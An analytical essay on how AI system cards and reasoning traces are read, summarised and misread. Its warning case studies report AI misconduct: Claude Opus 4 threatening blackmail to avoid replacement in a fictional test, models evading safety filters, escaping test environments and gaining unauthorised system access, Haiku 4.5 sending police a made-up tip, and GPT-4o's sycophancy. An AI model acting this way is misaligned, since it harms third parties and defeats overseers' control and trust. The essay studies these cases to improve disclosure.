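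People can now ask an AI model to summarise a system card, since 30,000 words fit easily into a single request, but there is reason to check what the summary leaves out. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original scientific texts. Most of the ten models tested drew broader conclusions than the originals did, even when prompted to be accurate. The odds of such a generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in human-written ones. Those models are several generations old, and the study used scientific texts, so the rates may be quite different for current models summarising system cards. But the error is the same as in Android Central's subheading, which presented a result from a particular test as a general statement about the model.

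A reader can reduce this risk by asking for each finding with its test conditions and page number, then opening the page for any finding that matters to the decision. It also makes sense to use a model from a different company, because a reader can't easily tell whether a model is impartial about its own card. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more willing than its recent models to follow instructions to state falsehoods that it judged mostly harmless.

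AI companies could find out which parts of a system card people read. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is available as linked web pages as well as a PDF, so OpenAI could count visits to each part and learn more than it would from counting PDF downloads.

### The argument over length

Specialists tend to want more detail. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card "stingy" after reading Anthropic's longer cards for Mythos and Opus 4.7. Detail lets outsiders check a company's conclusions. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 gives experts about as much help with chemical and biological weapons as the previous Mythos did. The executive summary omits a disagreement among the chemistry experts that the full section reports. Two thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4.

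A long card is also a record that someone may need later. Anthropic wrote in September that Mythos 5.1 had, in rare cases, worked around safety filters during internal use. An outside tester had also seen it exploit a flaw to read files beyond its test environment, which Anthropic rated as low severity. If a customer suffers something similar next year, a court or regulator can use the card to establish what Anthropic knew and when, even if nobody read the passage in September.

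But a long card can still be incomplete. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz contrasted Anthropic's 150-page card for that model with Google's brief one for Gemini 3 Pro, and complained that both companies described tests without giving the results. In a long card, a company can also bury bad news among dozens of expected results and still truthfully claim to have disclosed it. Much of the text repeats earlier cards, and readers can't tell which parts unless they have read those cards too.

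The two sides mostly have different readers in mind. An investigator with six months needs the full record, while a buyer with twenty minutes needs to find the right 16 pages. If Anthropic cut its cards in half, the buyer would still have an hour or more of reading, and the investigator would lose half the evidence. It would be better to keep the long version and make its contents easier to find.

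### What each kind of short version loses

**Executive summaries.** Anthropic's summary is about 1,500 words, or six minutes' reading, and is fairly candid. It describes the new model as "less honest under pressure" than recent ones. OpenAI opens the Astra card with seven numbered points, also published separately as its *Safety overview*. In one, OpenAI concedes that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Both summaries omit most test conditions. They also mainly compare the new model with the same company's older ones, which helps a customer decide whether to upgrade but is little use for choosing between suppliers.

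**Fixed tables** have the same rows for every model, so readers can compare them line by line. Anthropic publishes such tables on its Transparency Hub. The one for Opus 4.7 gives the release date and where customers can use the model, but under "Benchmarked Capabilities" it only refers the reader to Section 8 of the system card. *AI Transparency Atlas* proposes 20 to 30 machine-readable fields for all important models, including the exact names of tests. Exact names would help, though they wouldn't have settled the ExploitBench comparison, where both companies gave the same name. A fixed list can also miss new risks. After an incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI added a section to the Astra card on AI agents contacting one another without permission, a risk few people would have listed a year earlier.

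**Change lists.** A good list of changes can save a returning reader hours, but a newcomer can't use it without the earlier version. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists a credit to an outside organisation, corrected labels and American spelling before it gets to the company's safeguards on using the model for AI development. Anthropic should have put the safeguards first. Readers can't reliably make their own list by comparing old and new cards, since scores from earlier cards are, as OpenAI warns of its own, generally not comparable with the latest ones. A company has to run the old model on the new test and print both results, as OpenAI does for several models in the Astra card.

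Free Systems reduced each model's documents to a one-page card, something like a Pokémon card. Astra's has a capability score of 99, a few test results, two sentences on what the model does well and where it still falls short, and the length of the original, 28,000 words. A reader can look through all 28 cards in the time it takes to read a few pages of a system card. However, the cards leave out almost all the conditions attached to the results, and a single score of 99 looks far more precise than the evidence behind it. Free Systems also chose what to include, so the reader depends on its judgement about which results matter.

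A short version doesn't have to drop the conditions that change a number's meaning. This entry for a fixed table uses only facts from Anthropic's card:

> Mythos 5.1, which is open only to vetted users, produced a full exploit in 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs (54%) with its safeguards off. Each run was limited to 300 turns. In half the runs, the model was prompted to keep trying if it stopped early. The runs used the test authors' standard version of the software. Details are on pages 46–48.

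It takes about 15 seconds to read. If OpenAI filled in the same fields for Astra, the official could see at once whether 54% and 100% measured the same thing.

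## Stating a warning so that it is understood and acted on

When an AI product harms someone, people often go back to the system card and find a sentence mentioning the danger. They may conclude too quickly that the company knew and that everyone ignored the warning. Four questions help to decide whether the warning failed.

1. Did it name the specific hazard? If so, a reader could have listed beforehand some events that would count as the hazard and some that wouldn't.
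2. Did it reach someone who could act on it, such as a customer, a regulator or another team at the same company?
3. Did it come before the harm, with enough time left to do something?
4. Did anything change because of it, such as a test, a setting or a release date?

If nothing changed, the five steps from finding a disclosure to acting on it help to locate the reason.

### How hindsight improves old warnings

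A long system card can mention dozens of possible problems, many of them in vague terms. Suppose a card contains 40 vague warnings, each with a 5% chance of coming true in some form within two years. If the warnings are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one will come true. Someone who searches the card after that harm occurs will find the warning that fits it, and has no reason to count the others.

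Staff concerns can look more reliable in retrospect for the same reason. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, notes that models often seem odd during development and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. Suppose a company's testers try 100 updates, of which five have a serious fault. The testers feel uneasy about all five, but also about 25 of the 95 sound ones, so only one in six of the updates that worry them is faulty. Holding back all 30 might still be sensible if the faults are bad enough. But an outsider who hears only about one of the five will think the testers gave a clear warning and managers overruled them.

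A fairer method is to read the original document as it stood when it came out and ask what a recipient could have done with it then. It also helps to ask whether the warning would have fitted a very different outcome. If it would have fitted almost any outcome, it gave readers little reason to prepare for the one that happened.

### OpenAI's passage on emotional reliance

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 8, 2024) discusses, on page 20 in a section on societal effects, the risk that people would treat the model as human and come to depend on it. GPT-4o could reply in spoken conversation about as quickly as a person. Some early testers had talked as if they had a bond with it, saying things such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought that relationships with the model might reduce people's need for human company, which could help lonely people but might harm healthy relationships.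 It wrote that the cases it had seen "appear benign" but needed further investigation, and said it intended to study the subject further.

OpenAI did not report how many people had talked this way, describe what harmful dependence would look like, or advise users on how to avoid it. It was much more precise about another problem in the same card. In rare cases, the model had imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI added a filter that ends the conversation when this happens, and reported that the filter caught every meaningful deviation from the approved voices in internal tests. It also disclosed the filter's main drawback, that it might unnecessarily end conversations in languages other than English.

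The passage on reliance did reach the public. Tom's Guide's *GPT-4o voice is so good it could make users ‘emotionally attached’* (2024) treated reliance as a risk of the natural-sounding voice, which OpenAI had also emphasized. TechRadar's *OpenAI is worried that ChatGPT-4o users are developing feelings for the chatbot* used stronger words than OpenAI. Someone who only typed to the chatbot could have read either article and thought the warning didn't apply to them.

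On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company thought one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

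Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, because the standard test results looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company later called this the wrong decision. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release checks did not test for it. It was also researching emotional reliance, but more than eight months after the system card, that work was still not part of the release checks.

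In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI over GPT-4o. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI had designed it to foster psychological dependence. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. Adam died on April 11, two weeks before OpenAI finished rolling out the update it later withdrew, so that update can't have contributed. In November 2025 seven more suits alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

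The August 2024 passage came early enough, but it covered only part of the hazard. OpenAI had written about attachment to a humanlike voice, whereas the faulty update made the model flatter people who typed. The two are related, and OpenAI listed emotional over-reliance among the concerns the update raised. But a reader in 2024 could not have predicted from the card that a training signal based on users' ratings would make the model agree with them too much.

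The disclosure did not help users judge the risk or act on it. A parent who read page 20 carefully would have learned that some testers had become fond of the model, but not whether her son was at risk or what she could do about it. OpenAI's own staff knew about the problem and could have required a test before each release, so for them the only failure was in not acting on the warning.

The passage arguably did its job. In August 2024 OpenAI had only a few remarks from testers and no long-term evidence, so it could honestly offer little more than a research question. It published the question, the press repeated it, and the promised research existed by the following spring. But the failed update that OpenAI withdrew, rather than the card, led the company to say it would test for sycophancy before releases, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and explain known limitations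 even with small updates.

### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test

A striking result from one test in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 spread widely, often faster than the conditions attached to it.

Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible for the change was having an affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. This instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system shared its values, and more often when they implied the new system didn't.

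Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had other options, the model strongly preferred legitimate ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Anthropic also wrote that such extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. They did not seem to reflect a tendency the model had in ordinary contexts, according to Anthropic.

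Both "rare" and "84%" can be true, because "rare" describes extreme actions across everything Anthropic tried, while "84%" comes from a scenario built to produce them. Anthropic put "rare" on page 23 and "84%" on page 27 of a card of about 120 pages, so a reader who turned straight to the section on blackmail would see only the 84%.

News outlets varied in how much they kept:

- Fortune (2025) opened by reporting that the model "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced". It then gave the fictional setting, the instruction about long-term consequences and the lack of other options.
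- Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) mentioned that the emails were fictional and reported that the model attempted blackmail "on multiple occasions".
- PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* put "84% of rollouts" in its headline without the conditions. Few readers would know that a rollout is one run of a test.
- The Decoder used a headline that read like a report of a real event, and explained in the article that the threats were simulated.

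The journalists mostly included the fictional setting, at least in the body of the article. Fortune's opening was also close to Anthropic's own wording. Anthropic had written that the model "will often attempt to blackmail the engineer" and explained the lack of alternatives only in a later paragraph. PC Gamer's headline also quoted a finding by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, that the model engaged in strategic deception more than any other it had studied. But that finding concerned an early version that was much too willing to follow harmful instructions, a problem Anthropic had largely fixed before release.

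A retelling can preserve context by putting it first. Digital Watch's *Safety experiments spark debate over Anthropic’s Claude AI model* covered a later account of the tests by Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's policy chief. The article began with controlled experiments before mentioning the blackmail.

People certainly found this warning, but those who saw only a headline may have misunderstood it, and even careful readers would have struggled to judge what it meant for their own work. A company that planned to let Opus 4 read its staff's email might reasonably have wondered whether the model would threaten anyone. Anthropic's answer was "probably not", but it suggested no precautions for that company.

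Judged by the fourth question, though, this disclosure is the most successful of the three. Anthropic then tested leading models in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. In 2026 its researchers published a follow-up on agents that alter records or hide changes to code, so that developers could measure and guard against these failures. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced the blackmail to internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and that the company says it has removed the behaviour from newer models.

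But newer models are harder to check. In its card for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld full results from a set of extreme scenarios because the model's responses often identified them as tests.

Publicity of this kind can also discourage candour, and some companies might respond by writing vaguer warnings. *Claude 4 You*, Mowshowitz's review of the card, quotes David Manheim comparing Anthropic to the only car company that tracks how many people its cars kill or injure. That company would look far less safe than its rivals, though it would have the clearest incentive to improve. Putting the conditions in the same sentence as the number could have reduced the damage to Anthropic's reputation without hiding anything.

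### Claude's actions on real websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed four kinds of behaviour. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own tools.

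One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved murder. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had forbidden the model to log in, give personal data, buy anything or do anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms.

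The model sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic found it in its logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police about it on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police then found that the tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators.

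The extreme scenarios in Haiku 4.5's card included attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes, so readers would have learned little about web forms even from full results. Anthropic's documents on other models came closer to warning about this sort of thing. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* describes a February 2026 report in which Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had sent emails without permission. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest by hugobowne of the card for Mythos Preview, reports that the model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and that early customers were advised not to run it unmonitored.

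A customer needs to know the rate per task, because "fewer than 0.01%" of responses sounds negligible. An agent may produce 200 responses in a long task. If it worked around a restriction in 0.01% of its responses, about 2% of tasks would be affected, or 20 a day at a company running 1,000 of these tasks a day. The true figure could be much lower, because "fewer than 0.01%" is only an upper limit.

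Anthropic had reported in the Opus 4 card that the model sometimes emailed law enforcement in bulk during tests. That behavior differs from the Philadelphia tip, although with hindsight someone could present it as a prediction. Opus 4 was reporting wrongdoing it had found in the test scenario, whereas Haiku 4.5 made up a sighting to complete a task. A reader who prepared for the Opus 4 behavior would have kept the model away from evidence of crimes, but would not obviously have banned web forms.

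Anthropic itself gave the clearest response to its findings before October. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on July 30 that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs after a disclosure by OpenAI. The review found that some models had gained unauthorised access to real systems because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one of the changes that followed, a program that blocks a model's action if the model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. Haiku 4.5 had done neither; its testers had deliberately sent it to a real website, where it filled in a form.

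Anthropic also reran one of the July scenarios as a simulation in September. Two newer models took harmful actions much less often than the original model, but still did so at "concerning rates". Each time, they had first stated that the environment was simulated. Anyone who read that would have had good reason to supervise Claude closely around real systems.

The earlier disclosures never reached the Philadelphia police, and there is no reason to expect a police department to read system cards. The Anthropic staff who wrote the test instructions were the ones who needed the warning. An instruction such as "don't send anything to anyone" would have stopped the tip. It isn't clear whether the staff hadn't read the earlier findings or hadn't realized that the findings applied to their test. Either way, Anthropic had already published information that would have improved the instructions.

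The October report quickly worked as a warning to others. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and began changing its training. It also told each government agency involved and briefed the White House. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials then said AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models. The harm seems to have been small. None of the 20 incomplete visa applications that Claude agents had filed with the State Department went any further. But the Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable", and a direct message in July would have helped them more than any published report.

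### What a usable warning states

A reader can act on a warning that covers what the model did, how often and under what conditions it did so, whether to expect the behavior in ordinary use, and what to do about it. A warning in the Opus 4 card covers most of this. Anthropic found that the model sometimes took drastic steps when it discovered serious wrongdoing by its users, and told readers which instructions made this likely.

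| | Emotional reliance (GPT-4o) | Blackmail (Opus 4) | Drastic initiative (Opus 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happened | Some people talked as if they had a bond with the model | The model threatened to reveal an affair | The model locked users out or emailed the press and police |
| How often, and when | No count, in early testing | 84% of runs in one version of a fictional scenario | "Frequently", when it found serious wrongdoing, had access to a command line and had instructions such as "take initiative" |
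| Expected in ordinary use? | Not known | Apparently not | Only in a milder, helpful form |
| What to do | No advice | No advice | Be careful with such instructions where the work could look unethical |

A company that builds an accounting assistant can act on the last column right away by deleting "take initiative" from the assistant's instructions or by not giving it access to the command line.

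An author who doesn't know how common a problem is should say so, and still give the reader something to do. OpenAI could have written in 2024: "A few testers spoke to the model as if to a friend. We didn't count them and don't know whether long use is harmful. If you are talking to it instead of to people you know, take a break and tell one of them about it." This warning claims no more than the evidence supported, and its advice is easy to follow and unlikely to do harm if the worry is mistaken.

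Authors should include a number in the third item more often than they do. "We haven't seen this in ordinary use" could rest on 50 conversations or 5 million. If a company checks 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no cases, the true rate is probably below 3 in 10,000 (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number checked). In a product with a million conversations a day, that could still mean up to 300 cases a day. The company should publish how many conversations it checked so that readers can calculate the limit themselves.

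Advice must also be something the recipient can act on. A company with engineers and access to the logs can follow "Monitor the model", but a teenager using a chatbot cannot. Where recipients differ that much, the author should end the warning with a separate sentence for each.

### Rewriting the blackmail warning

Anthropic could have put this version in its executive summary and repeated it above the details. The facts come from its card, but the advice at the end is new.

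> In a test with a fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs. The model had read emails implying that the engineer was about to replace it with a more capable system and was having an affair. We had told it to consider the long-term consequences for its goals, and its only options were to blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it can object in legitimate ways, such as by emailing managers, it is much more likely to do that than to resort to blackmail. We don't expect blackmail in ordinary use. For companies that let the model handle email, we recommend giving it access only to the mailboxes it needs and having a person approve any message about its own replacement or about someone's private life.

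The words "in a fictional test" come before the number because a reporter or official may repeat only the first sentence. "Runs" replaces "rollouts". Anthropic's four qualifications now appear together, so readers don't have to reconcile page 23 with page 27.

Anthropic should also say how many times it ran the test. A result of 84% would be accurate to within about 14 percentage points with 25 runs, and to within about 2 with 1,000 runs. The number of runs wouldn't change what a customer does about email, but a researcher would need it to tell whether the next model is better.

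Following the advice takes up some of the customer's time, since a person has to check some of the messages. A company that sends 2,000 routine emails a day could not check them all, so the last sentence limits approval to the kinds of message that the test involved. A company that can't reliably pick those out could have the model draft emails and its staff send them.

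## Showing a model's reasoning without misleading the reader

Someone reading a reasoning trace usually has just one answer to judge, unlike someone reading a system card. Suppose she asks a chatbot how much paint she needs for a room 5 metres long, 4 metres wide and 2.5 metres high. It answers "4.5 litres" and shows a few lines of working, in which the walls are 45 square metres and a litre of paint covers 10 square metres.

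She might read those lines to find out how the model arrived at 4.5, perhaps because she wants to know whether it would handle her next question the same way. They help with that only if they are a true record of what produced the number. Or she might read them to check whether 4.5 is right, in which case their origin doesn't matter, because anyone can check a calculation regardless of who wrote it. (This one is correct for a single coat, and she will probably need two.)

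In tests, readers did badly at working out what had influenced a model. Reasoning traces helped them somewhat in recognising right answers but hardly at all in catching wrong ones.

### What users see

Most people who use the leading chatbots never see a full reasoning trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary. DeepSeek shows the full trace of its R1 model, which is why so many of the experiments use R1.

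Few users would read a full reasoning trace. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small DeepSeek model that produces more than 15,000 tokens on an average mathematical question. That is roughly 11,000 words, or about 45 minutes of reading.

Some chatbots also display "thinking" that contains no reasoning about the question. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people ask a chatbot for advice about a habit and about a difficult feeling. For five seconds before the advice appeared, some of them saw a statement of the chatbot's intentions. In one, the chatbot promised guidance based on "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies", although the researchers generated everybody's advice with the same prompt. People who saw statements about expertise gave the chatbot 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared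 with 61.7 from people who saw no thinking. Statements about emotional support made it seem warmer. A company that wants to inform its users should leave such statements out, because they raise trust but contain no information about the advice.

### Learning how the model reached its answer

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning trace influenced a later one. They used traces that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, wrote for 15 school arithmetic problems. To identify the influences, they deleted one earlier sentence, left the rest unchanged, and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence.

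In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in total. The model's trace arrives at the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to say which of four earlier sentences the model had needed in order to write it:

- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the length of each sprint
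- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C, though most readers would probably choose B because it contains the fact in question. Without C, the model would have started its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Deleting B made no real difference, presumably because the model could still read the length of a sprint in the problem.

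Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree each answered 50 of these four-option questions. They saw the start of the replacement sentence as a hint, and the best scorers earned a bonus. On average they got 29% right, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. People who spent longer on a question did no better, nor did those with a scientific background. The most popular answer to each question was right 40% of the time, so the group as a whole did better than chance, but its consensus was still usually wrong.

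Scores also depended on the model. People got 38% right on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. Their sense of what mattered in Qwen-3's traces led them away from the correct option.

These results are strong evidence that people can't predict the effect of deleting a sentence, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how a model solves a problem, because deletion may capture wording more than reasoning. If a fact appears twice, deleting either copy may change nothing, so the test can count both as having no influence even though the answer depends on the fact. The test can also give great weight to a filler phrase. In a problem about the price of 16 glasses, the model had already worked out the answer, $64, when it wrote "Wait, is that right?" Without the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see", it would have skipped this check and gone straight to stating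 the total. A reader who missed that connection could still have followed the arithmetic. Levy and colleagues also tested only easy problems that both models solved, and looked at one influence at a time.

In a later study, *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's influence on the final answer instead of the next sentence. They stopped a trace after each step and let the model finish from there 50 times. They counted a step as consequential if adding it clearly changed how often the model reached its original answer, by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry problem, the trace contained two sentences that look equally important, each raising a possible mistake. The first was about the problem's setup and did not change the model's chance of reaching its original answer. The second was about the position of one point. There the model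 found a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues then tested whether readers could identify the consequential steps from the text. The readers were AI models, some trained for the task, so the results apply to people only by analogy. Fewer than 2% of the steps in the main set of traces were consequential. When the trained models picked the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, 55% to 60% of their picks were correct in traces that ended in a wrong answer, about as high as the noise in the measurements allowed. In traces that ended in a right answer, only 8% to 16% of their picks were correct.

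Du and colleagues warn that this contrast may be partly spurious. In traces with wrong answers, the consequential step is often the one where the model states its answer, which is easy to find. Their main tests also used traces from a very small model. Even so, the result is discouraging for a student who reads a successful trace to learn which idea solved the problem, because there may be no such step. In 61% of the small model's responses with reasoning mode on, the model was more likely than not to end up right at the first step and remained so throughout, so no single later step decided the outcome.

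A trace can also look like an argument when something else determined the answer. Du and colleagues asked the same model who was in the wrong in 100 everyday moral disputes, then added a hint that favoured one side. The model's agreement with the side the hint favoured rose from 37% to 95%, while the share of responses with any consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. A reader of the hinted traces would have seen the model weighing the case, but in most of them no step made a measurable difference.

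Readers can't rely on their own sense of having understood a model's reasoning. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), 100 people rated traces for questions about the timing of events, with 25 people for each type of trace. Raw R1 traces scored about 3.3 to 3.5 out of 5 on being easy to follow, complete and consistent with the facts. Summaries of the same traces scored about 4.2 to 4.6, and readers found them much less demanding. The significance tests compared the raw traces with traces written by an algorithm, not with the summaries. Readers also rated the summaries higher on having no major gaps or missing steps (4.5, against 3.3 for the raw traces), even though the researchers had made the summaries by cutting each trace to under 100 words.

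Palod and colleagues found something similar when they asked people whether what they had read helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 56.5% of full traces and 64% of summaries. The highest figure, 83%, was for explanations by a different model, which was given only the question and the answer and told to explain why the answer was correct. That model had no access to R1's trace, so its explanations couldn't describe how R1 reached its answer.

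### Judging whether the answer is right

Palod and colleagues' experiment mainly tested whether explanations help people judge answers they can't check themselves. Participants had finished high school, and the problems came from the much harder entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person saw eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four wrongly. Participants earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly.

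There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the AI's answer. The others also saw the full trace, a summary of it, an explanation of why the answer was right, or a set of arguments for and against the answer. Palod and colleagues measured false trust, which they define like this:

> False trust = wrong answers that people judged right ÷ all answers that people judged right

If someone judges ten answers to be right and four of them are wrong, her false trust is 40%.

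| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | All judgements that were correct | False trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.9% | 46.7% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 76.0% | 44.8% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 47.8% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Explanation of why it is right | 75.0% | 41.6% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

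The rejection rates are calculated from the other figures. Half of the answers were right, so the overall share of correct judgements is the average of the acceptance rate for right answers and the rejection rate for wrong ones. The rejection rate is therefore twice the overall share minus the acceptance rate. For people who saw only the answer, that is 2 × 53.8 − 60.9 = 46.7.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. Their figures for full traces don't fit that description well. Full traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only about 2, from 53.3% to 55.2%, whereas pure persuasion would have raised both by similar amounts. Another of their tables shows acceptance of wrong answers falling by 0.2 points. People who saw a trace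 made more correct judgements overall than people who saw only an answer, and as many as those who saw arguments on both sides.

The paper also reports that traces and explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone, but in its results, the group that saw only the answer had the highest false trust. Palod and colleagues attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right answers from wrong ones without an explanation. That may be so, but it would mean the explanations were informative.

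The criticism that explanations persuade people applies more to the one-sided ones. They raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 5 points, and people found them the most helpful. But the groups were too small for firm conclusions. Each percentage in the first two columns is based on about 100 judgements, so the 15-point rise has a margin of error of at least 13 points, and a gap of 2 or 5 points could easily be due to chance.

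People who saw the full trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and there is no sign that the trace helped them catch any. Reading a trace to find mistakes may be a waste of time, at least for someone who doesn't know the subject well.

Readers seem to have treated a trace that made sense to them as a sign that the answer was right. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36% of the time when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were correct more often in the second case (67% against 56%). Most of the answers that followed a muddled trace were wrong, so the muddle was a useful warning, which a tidy summary may remove. The summaries in this experiment, which are closest to what most products show, barely improved on showing the answer alone.

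### Why arguments on both sides helped with wrong answers

DeepSeek V3, another of the company's models, wrote the arguments for and against. For each answer, it wrote up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong. The group that read these arguments rejected 53% of wrong answers, the highest share of the five groups, and also accepted somewhat more right answers than people who saw only the answer.

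The difference from the one-sided explanations probably comes from the instructions. DeepSeek V3 had to explain why each answer was correct even when it wasn't, so readers of the one-sided version saw a fluent defence of every mistake. When it also had to argue against each answer, there was a real error to find if the answer was wrong, but it could only speculate if the answer was right. In the paper's example of a correct answer to a calculus problem, the case against the answer lists mistakes someone might make, such as getting a sign wrong, but doesn't identify any in the answer itself. A reader who couldn't solve the problem might still notice that one side was much weaker. Palod and colleagues compare this to peer review, in which an editor weighs the strengths and weaknesses that reviewers list. Although this explanation for the difference is plausible, the experiment didn't test it.

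Compared with the full trace, arguments on both sides led people to reject 8 more of every 100 wrong answers, but also 8 more of every 100 right ones. These effects balance out when half of the answers are wrong, as the researchers deliberately arranged. If a model were right 90% of the time and readers behaved exactly as they did in the experiment, two-sided arguments would lead them to reject about 8 more wrong answers and about 75 more right ones out of every 1,000 answers. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which might be true for the dose of a medicine but probably not for a recipe.

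The same calculation shows why comparing false trust between models with different error rates is misleading. With the model that is right 90% of the time, false trust would be about 7% with two-sided arguments, 7% with a full trace and 9% with the answer alone. Someone who accepted every answer without reading anything would have a false trust rate of 10%. All of these figures are far below the 41% to 47% in the experiment, even though readers are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

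The best format also seemed to depend on what the reader already knew. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem.

| Share of judgements that were correct | Answer only | Full trace | Summary | Arguments for and against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80% | 64% | 79% | 62% |
| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47% | 62% | 52% | 64% |
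| "I cannot solve this" | 47% | 59% | 57% | 57% |

These subgroups are even smaller, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But it makes sense that people who knew the answer did best when they saw only the AI's answer and compared it with their own. A long trace, or a list of things that might be wrong, could only give them reasons to doubt what they knew. People who couldn't solve the problem did better with any of the three formats than with the answer alone.

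### What readers overlook

People are much better at noticing some mistakes in a model's reasoning than others. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues had 800 people each read one AI judgement, with its explanation, on whether the behaviour in a picture and caption was morally acceptable. The researchers had inserted a mistake into most of the explanations, and they asked each person directly whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

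| What the researchers had done to the explanation | Readers who reported an error |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 15.5% |
| Removed an important step | 39.4% |
| Added an invented detail | 66.3% |
| Added a contradiction | 69.0% |

Omissions are hard to notice because nothing on the page points to them. Even the 39% figure is probably too high, since about 15% of readers reported an error where there was none, and no researcher asks ordinary users to look for errors. On a seven-point scale, readers who missed an error trusted the model about as much as readers of a sound explanation did (3.1 and 3.2), while those who noticed one rated their trust at 2.0.

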